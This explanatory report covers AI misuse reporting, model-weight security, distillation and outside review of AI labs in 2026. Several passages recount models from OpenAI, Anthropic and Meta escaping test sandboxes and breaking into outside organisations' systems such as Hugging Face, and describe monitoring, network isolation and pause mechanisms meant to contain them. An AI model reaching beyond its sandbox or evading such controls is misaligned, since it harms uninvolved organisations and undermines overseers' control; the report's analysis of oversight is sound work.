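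Influence campaigns have a more standard measure, the Breakout Scale. It rises with a campaign's reach, from Category One, for material that stays in a single community on one platform, to Category Six. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew little response from real readers, so Anthropic put it in Category Two. The highest rating in the report was Category Four, for a Russian operation whose material aired daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

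OpenAI uses the same scale. A month later, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported just two campaigns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI put one of them, a Russian effort to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, in Category Five, and that it had never before disrupted anything at that level. The operatives controlled a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that much of what the centre published was those people's own research.

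In the most successful campaign OpenAI had found, the operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, so the campaign was not mainly a product of AI writing. The reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the operatives' plans. But people have reason to exaggerate their success to a boss, so the operatives' claims of planting stories needed checking against what newspapers published.

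### What outsiders can learn from the reports

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of abuse exists. A few documented cases are enough to show that security services use commercial chatbots to watch dissidents, something researchers could only predict in 2018.

Published case studies are poor evidence of how common abuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Counts of banned accounts aren't a reliable measure either. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a rise in that number could mean more abuse or better detection. Both the case studies and the counts also leave out anyone the company failed to notice.

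Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. This finding is among the more reassuring ones, but the same gap makes it hard to interpret. Stronger safeguards are a likely reason for it. However, few people had access to Mythos, Fable was on general sale for only the last part of the period, and the most careful abusers may have escaped detection.

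Outsiders can check some of the claims in the September report but not others, so one X user was partly right to complain that Anthropic says things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without question (The National, 2026). For its cyber and influence cases, Anthropic published web domains, network addresses and account names that other investigators can examine. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, two months earlier. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many technical details, for understandable reasons, so readers mostly have to take its word.

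Companies also have interests in what they report. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had just resigned over the industry's conduct. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres and would benefit if people came to see that complaint as foreign propaganda, though it acknowledged that the underlying debate was legitimate.

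An AI company that sees only its own users' chats can't find attacks that used other models. Google partly overcomes this limit through its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. Mandiant starts from the victim, so it can find AI-assisted attacks that never involved Google's Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both Mandiant's work and abuse of Gemini.

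### Sharing information between companies

Abusers often use several models, so each developer may see only part of an operation. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described Chinese users who appeared to have used both OpenAI's models and another American lab's. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The Chinese dating studio used Claude to hold the conversations, and other companies' models to edit the photographs and suggest replies for its human staff.

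Companies sometimes share what they find directly with each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then found a user who was having Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and presenting them as the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One, so the tip apparently helped stop it before it reached many people.

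The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the wet-lab trial, has tried to make such exchanges more regular. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, worrying capabilities, and model weaknesses such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends.

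The agreement is voluntary, and a company may hesitate to tell a competitor about a weakness in its own product or hand over information about its users. Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage responsible sharing. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. That would matter for users like the operator of the biology platform, who looked for a model that would answer after Claude refused.

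## Protecting model weights and test environments

A stolen model is as hard to control as an open-weight one. Account bans, identity checks, filters and abuse monitoring all depend on the model running on the developer's own servers, and a thief can train away the model's refusals. In 2026 developers also had to deal with models that escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

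### What a thief gains

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) studied model theft and focused on the weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about a model, including the data, research and computing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, a thief could generate a million words for less than $7.

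The thief would also need to know the model's design. The design is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers have to know it and an expert might work it out from the weights. A company has a better chance of guarding the weights, because those of a leading model fill terabytes of storage and very few people need to read all of them. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

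### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts judged how feasible each method would be for five categories of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each category.

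| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Log-ins with a second proof of identity; records of who used sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; tests by outside security experts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and the company's own staff | Software that lets people use the weights but not copy them; approval by several people |
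| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the controls of those below it. RAND also called for overlapping defences in case one failed, with two independent layers at Level 3, four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

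Even a good defence can fail if enough attackers try. RAND thought that the most capable states could each run more than 100 Level 4 operations a year, against all their targets. Suppose that 100 of these went after one AI company and that each had an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

The experts largely agreed about the controls for Levels 1 and 2, but not about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and RAND did not offer any of them as a formal standard.

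RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, tries to turn that level into requirements for data centres in which people can still work productively.

### The levels in company policies

Early company frameworks promised stronger security for more dangerous models but gave few details. OpenAI's first framework, which METR quotes, promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model graded high or critical. RAND designed its security levels partly to give such policies something concrete to refer to.

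Google now has a standard called Security Level 2+ for models whose abilities someone could badly misuse. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it builds on RAND's Level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company go ahead with less security if it judges that adequate for another reason, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level.

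Google argues that some protections help society only if every relevant company adopts them. This is partly true of security, since a thief will target whichever company has the weakest protection for a given ability. But if developers only have to match each other, none has to improve. Anthropic once committed to Level 4 for later models, but since February 2026 it has only recommended that level to the whole industry.

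### What ASL-3 security required

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about its security measures. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls that the company added for Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company laptops run only approved programs. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review, and decoy systems help to reveal intruders.

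Most of these are standard practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic considered its limit on outgoing data more unusual. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company caps the flow out of the secure area at 10 megabytes a second, the same copy takes more than two days:

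2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 56 hours

Security staff then have much longer to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until even a thief already deep in its systems would find it very hard to finish the theft before someone noticed.

The standard also covered staffing and outside checks. Anthropic had expected to need 5–10% of its employees working in security, and 5.2% were doing so when it activated ASL-3. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the original design, and the company planned further audits.

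ASL-3 is not meant to stop state hackers who specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That may be true of a state with its own weapons scientists, but a state could also pass the weights on to others.

Anthropic also excluded from the threats ASL-3 covers any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The argument about states does not apply to these employees, because a disgruntled engineer has no weapons programme and could post the files online. RAND's Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 was less demanding on this point.

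### Where protection stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's Level 3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at Level 3 can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was fully at Level 3.

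Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because an outsider can't easily see, for example, whether two people really have to approve each request for the weights. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

There is much less doubt that the companies fall short of Level 4. In August Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its security did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine previously unknown flaws in new ways. It added that no leading developer met that standard, but that it was investing heavily to do so.

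Level 3 may also give less protection than it did in 2024. At that level, RAND assumed that an attacker might know of some unreported flaws. It left attackers with large numbers of them to Level 4, because it associated that ability with states. Claude Mythos Preview has since found thousands of such flaws in a few weeks. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). The case suggests how much a very small team can now attempt, although breaking into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights.

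AI developers have other secrets worth stealing besides model weights. A research method can leak in a short conversation or from a screen that a visitor sees, and limits on outgoing data don't prevent that. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. The cryptographic attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December are knowledge of this kind, and a written proof takes up far less data than a model's weights.

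### Hiring from the intelligence services

AI companies have responded to the threat of spying by hiring people with intelligence experience. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired former US intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises these findings from a *Financial Times* investigation.

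OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on the company's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has put turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

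Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees. The new staff therefore work on the risk from employees who already have access, which ASL-3 left open. They are permanent staff with a defined job, so this part of security depends less on a few worried individuals.

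### What stronger security costs

Stronger security slows research by making it harder for researchers to access the model they are studying. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could protect its weights only if it limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered this impractical or unnecessary. A company can reduce the conflict between security and research by building tools that let researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it, but these tools take work to build and won't suit every experiment.

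Security becomes severely inconvenient at the top levels. At Level 5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure. Commercial models also have to stay online for customers, and nobody had a proven way to do that with Level 5 protection. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

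OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports this. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing being monitored drew particular attention. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it. Monitoring 100 units of work takes another 20 units, or one-sixth of the total of 120, and unmonitored work needs no extra computing. That is still a lot of computing for a company that is always short of chips.

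A company that accepts these costs may fall behind its competitors, so the case for regulation applies here too. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wanted the government to help the companies as well, by giving them classified assessments of the threats they face.

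### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers. RAND included this technique, called distillation, in its list of threats, though its experts agreed that they were very unsure how well attacks specific to AI would work.

The copier learns faster if it can see the model's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose a model continuing the sentence "She went to see her" gives "doctor" a probability of 60%, "mother" 30% and "lawyer" 10%. An ordinary user sees only one word and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate these probabilities. Hiding most of them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, therefore makes distillation harder. At Level 3, RAND also recommends limiting the number of requests from each log-in.

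Distillation copies a model more slowly and less completely than theft. The distiller needs its own computers and a fairly good model to start from, and the copy may be strong only at the kinds of task the distiller asked about. But distillation is harder to detect, because the requests can look like a busy customer's and the distiller can spread them over many accounts. The copy doesn't include the original developer's filters, and the distiller decides what it will refuse.

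On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. The technique is common and not in itself illegal. The American complaint is mainly about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products.

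People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic discovered that several Chinese companies were secretly sending their customers' requests to Claude, partly for distillation. That is good evidence that distillation occurs, but outsiders can't work out how much it improved the companies' models without knowing what else went into the training.

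### How testing became a security risk

Most of these defences keep intruders out of an AI company, but an attack can also start inside one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident rather than misuse, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

Tests of hacking ability are risky because evaluators ask the model to break into something and, as in other capability tests, often turn off its safeguards and give it tools. They run the test in a *sandbox*, a closed set of computers where the model should be able to reach only practice targets. If the sandbox has a flaw, a model that is good at finding flaws may use it to reach computers outside the sandbox while trying to complete its task.

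In July, Anthropic revealed similar incidents in which Claude models had escaped their intended limits and hacked other organisations' systems (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute observed similar behaviour in Mythos. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek. Three companies have been affected, so carelessness by a single team is unlikely to be the cause. The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

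OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access, with better ways for users to see and control what the model was doing.

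### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic paused its security testing after the July incidents and was resuming it by 1 September, with tighter security and changes to how it trains its models. It changed the training because it blamed the incidents partly on misalignment in the models, as well as on faulty security. Kobie reports that when Anthropic announced the restart, its own review was still under way and it was still planning an independent review by METR. OpenAI had already published METR's review of the Hugging Face incident.

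The distinction affects what will prevent a repeat. A company can repair a faulty sandbox, but if the model is inclined to go through any gap it finds, the next gap will cause another incident. It is harder to verify that training has changed that inclination, because a model that behaves well in one test may not do so in another. Anthropic was sensible to change both the sandbox and the model, though it accepted some risk by restarting before it had finished investigating.

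Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused all research in which its leading models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then restored a limited, more secure way to run code, and reviewed each type of work separately before letting it restart. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority as space opened up in the new, safer systems.

By 18 August OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It had also begun to rearrange its networks so that one compromised program could not reach the internet or other internal systems on its own. It removed services shared by many projects, reduced the permanent permissions of staff and programs, and started using its own models to continually test these barriers for weak points by attacking them. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered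 riskiest, and had not monitored some training and testing with tools. It has since expanded its monitors, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

Even if OpenAI met its targets, the August system could take an hour to pause suspicious work, and a capable model can do a lot of damage in that time. The rules of 18 November keep training off the internet and shorten part of this delay. According to 日本時事新聞, work stops automatically if a model gets online anyway, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For less obvious problems, the delay still depends on how quickly someone decides to give the order.

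Cutting off the internet during all training works even when the company has misjudged a model, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face incident, because the barrier doesn't depend on the company's estimate.

However, isolation makes some tests less informative. Customers use these models with web browsers, email and other online services, which a sealed sandbox can only imitate. A model may also recognize a test more easily if nothing outside the sandbox ever responds. OpenAI will still need to find out how its models behave with real internet access, and the safest way is to give them that access gradually, under close monitoring, before customers do.

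## Safety teams, boards and outside reviewers

Inside each AI company, a few people decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use or sell. Safety staff prepare the evidence, executives decide, and the board can sometimes reverse the decision. Outside reviewers see more of the evidence than they used to, but they can't stop a release.

### Who makes the decision

Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, staff specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may train or release.

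The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on a comparison with the risk from other companies' models. The Trust can demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

Between reports, the officer approves decisions about particular models and checks that major contracts fit the policy. But Anthropic has not specified in the policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can remove the officer. The post could restrain the chief executive or be a formality, depending on who holds it. The board must vote on any change to the policy and must consult the Trust.

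At Google DeepMind, a corporate body must approve the safety case before a dangerous model goes on general release. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the chief executive, who makes the decision, and the board can overrule it.

OpenAI's advisers have less formal power than Anthropic's officer, who shares in the decision, but OpenAI has put its board's right to reverse decisions in writing. A board that reverses a decision after launch can still withdraw a hosted model, though it has to overrule a chief executive who has already put the product on sale.

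### From worried employees to permanent teams

The OpenAI policy staff and others who raised the alarm over GPT-2 in 2019 had no threshold to apply. By 2020, OpenAI routinely checked customers' plans for GPT-3, whether or not anyone was alarmed, but these checks covered customers' products, not the dangers of the next model.

In 2023 OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to assess whether new models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. Anthropic appointed an officer the same year to oversee its own policy on such risks. A standing team can continue its work after a worried employee leaves, but the company can still reorganise it or dismiss its members.

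### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). No one appeared to have lost their job. The company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

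OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who had published the article without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

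In both accounts, different people look after different risks, and the disagreement is largely about whether those people still make up a team. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a full view of the risks. Jain's position partly answers this concern, although one manager who receives several reports may not compare the risks as closely as a team that works on them together.

Some evidence suggests that the work itself continued. About a week after the reported closure, OpenAI's tests of Astra led it to restrict work with the model. But the Astra case involved one kind of danger, at a time when the whole company was worried about hacking, so it is weaker evidence that a less topical risk would get the same attention.

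### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The newspaper later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who received it.

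The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups giving their side. Korbak wrote on X that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had given him no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In the letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

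OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that OpenAI applied to them. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. OpenAI has good reason to guard its research, but it had asked METR to investigate, and an investigator learns little from employees who are afraid to answer questions. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

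### How staff can object

Beyond any legal protection, employees depend on reporting channels that the company sets up. Anthropic's July policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and at least one option is an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must tell the board at once about a confirmed breach that seriously affects safety.

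Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts not to criticise the company) to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

However, all of these reports go to someone inside the company, and the company judges whether they are justified. Anthropic commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but only of the main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the required people had signed a Risk Report, but would not have to assess whether they should have signed it.

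### Scoring the written policies

Outsiders need no permission to read what companies have published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI reviewed what twelve companies had published as of December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave some more weight than others. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage, for 780 scores in all. For each score, they quoted the passages behind it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

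Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, was 54%. For example, if there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%, their totals would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
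|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the risks are | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring them and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, has by far the largest gap between the typical company and the ceiling. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. Most companies had not done so. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and it was generally unclear who had the final say or a veto over actions such as pausing development.

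Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. A company that tests only for weapons and hacking may miss a new kind of misuse until its investigators come across it.

Anthropic's score of 34% is a rating of its documents, not a measure of how safe the company is. A company with an excellent risk officer would get no credit for the post if its framework didn't mention it, and a company could earn points for promises it didn't keep. The researchers mostly gave credit for having a commitment, not for its quality, and they acknowledged that the scoring involved judgement. The benchmark came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, and other experts might weight the criteria differently.

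The researchers accept that the standard is demanding for a young industry. The peer ceiling is a fairer test because at least one company has already adopted every practice in it. The scores also predate February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and decided to start publishing Risk Reports, so they may no longer describe the leader well.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

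A reviewer needs to see a company's private evidence to judge whether the company has estimated a risk correctly. METR has become the best-known group doing this for AI developers, although it earlier explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. In October 2025 it published a *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

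METR's reviews have sometimes been unfavourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report.

On 20 October METR published a review of part of the next report, from August. The review covered misalignment rather than misuse by customers, but it is still useful evidence of how much an outsider can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*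 (2026) noted.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as "relatively lightweight". They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

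The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This makes their agreement less reassuring, because the main reason for it weakens with each more capable model.

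Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied on the examples Anthropic chose to show them and had not gone through the underlying records.

### From ten days of access to a desk in the office

Outside evaluators have often had little time with a model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR, which was not paid, had access to the model for ten business days to assess its ability to do AI research. METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR 2026). METR drafted the summary of its findings, but Anthropic could edit it before both published the final text.

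On 15 October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over this kind of contact.

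Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's next two publications, on 5 November, still came under broader terms that allowed Anthropic to redact anything not already public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could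 publish its main conclusions and describe most of what was missing, so readers knew that they could not check METR's judgement for themselves.

Preparing for a review can expose a mistake. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts that METR had requested, its staff realised that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, and they found a fourth incident there, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

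### Do companies mark their own homework?

Williams and Freund used this phrase about Anthropic in February 2026, when the company's new policy required outside review only in rare cases. The August report supports their view in one respect. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it disclosed a gap in the classifiers against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic's own checks took eleven months to find. The company deserves credit for admitting the gap. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

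Anthropic gives two main reasons for limiting outside review. The first is that some of the evidence could help criminals or competitors. That is a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak or the details of a training method, but a poor one for withholding them from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic largely conceded this by giving METR an office.

A second problem is that few organisations can carry out outside reviews. Anthropic still calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment, because there are no established reviewers or procedures. The same organisation, METR, has examined Anthropic's reports, OpenAI's break-in and the internal use of AI at four companies, and six people cannot read all the records of a company that keeps hundreds of millions of transcripts. But Williams and Freund pointed out that a company that promises to work with reviewers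 gives people a reason to set up more reviewing organisations. Anthropic now also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that even a well-staffed reviewer could do a proper audit yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Cotra would rather companies publish more of the evidence so that many researchers can work out what the standard should be. This is less of a problem for misuse, because testers can try to get past a filter.

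In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with or in a relationship with anyone there, but it does not exclude friends. Gyges says that an accountant would face stricter rules, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside under them.

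Friendly reviewers can still be critical, and METR's October findings were ones a company would be unlikely to write about itself. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a government body with legal powers over the bank, but Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

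## Government testing and legal duties

A government can give an outside examiner powers that a company can't take away. From 2023, though, governments mostly asked AI developers for promises and tested models only with the developers' consent. Binding duties for the most advanced models began to apply in the European Union in August 2025. The US government went further in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release.

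### The White House commitments

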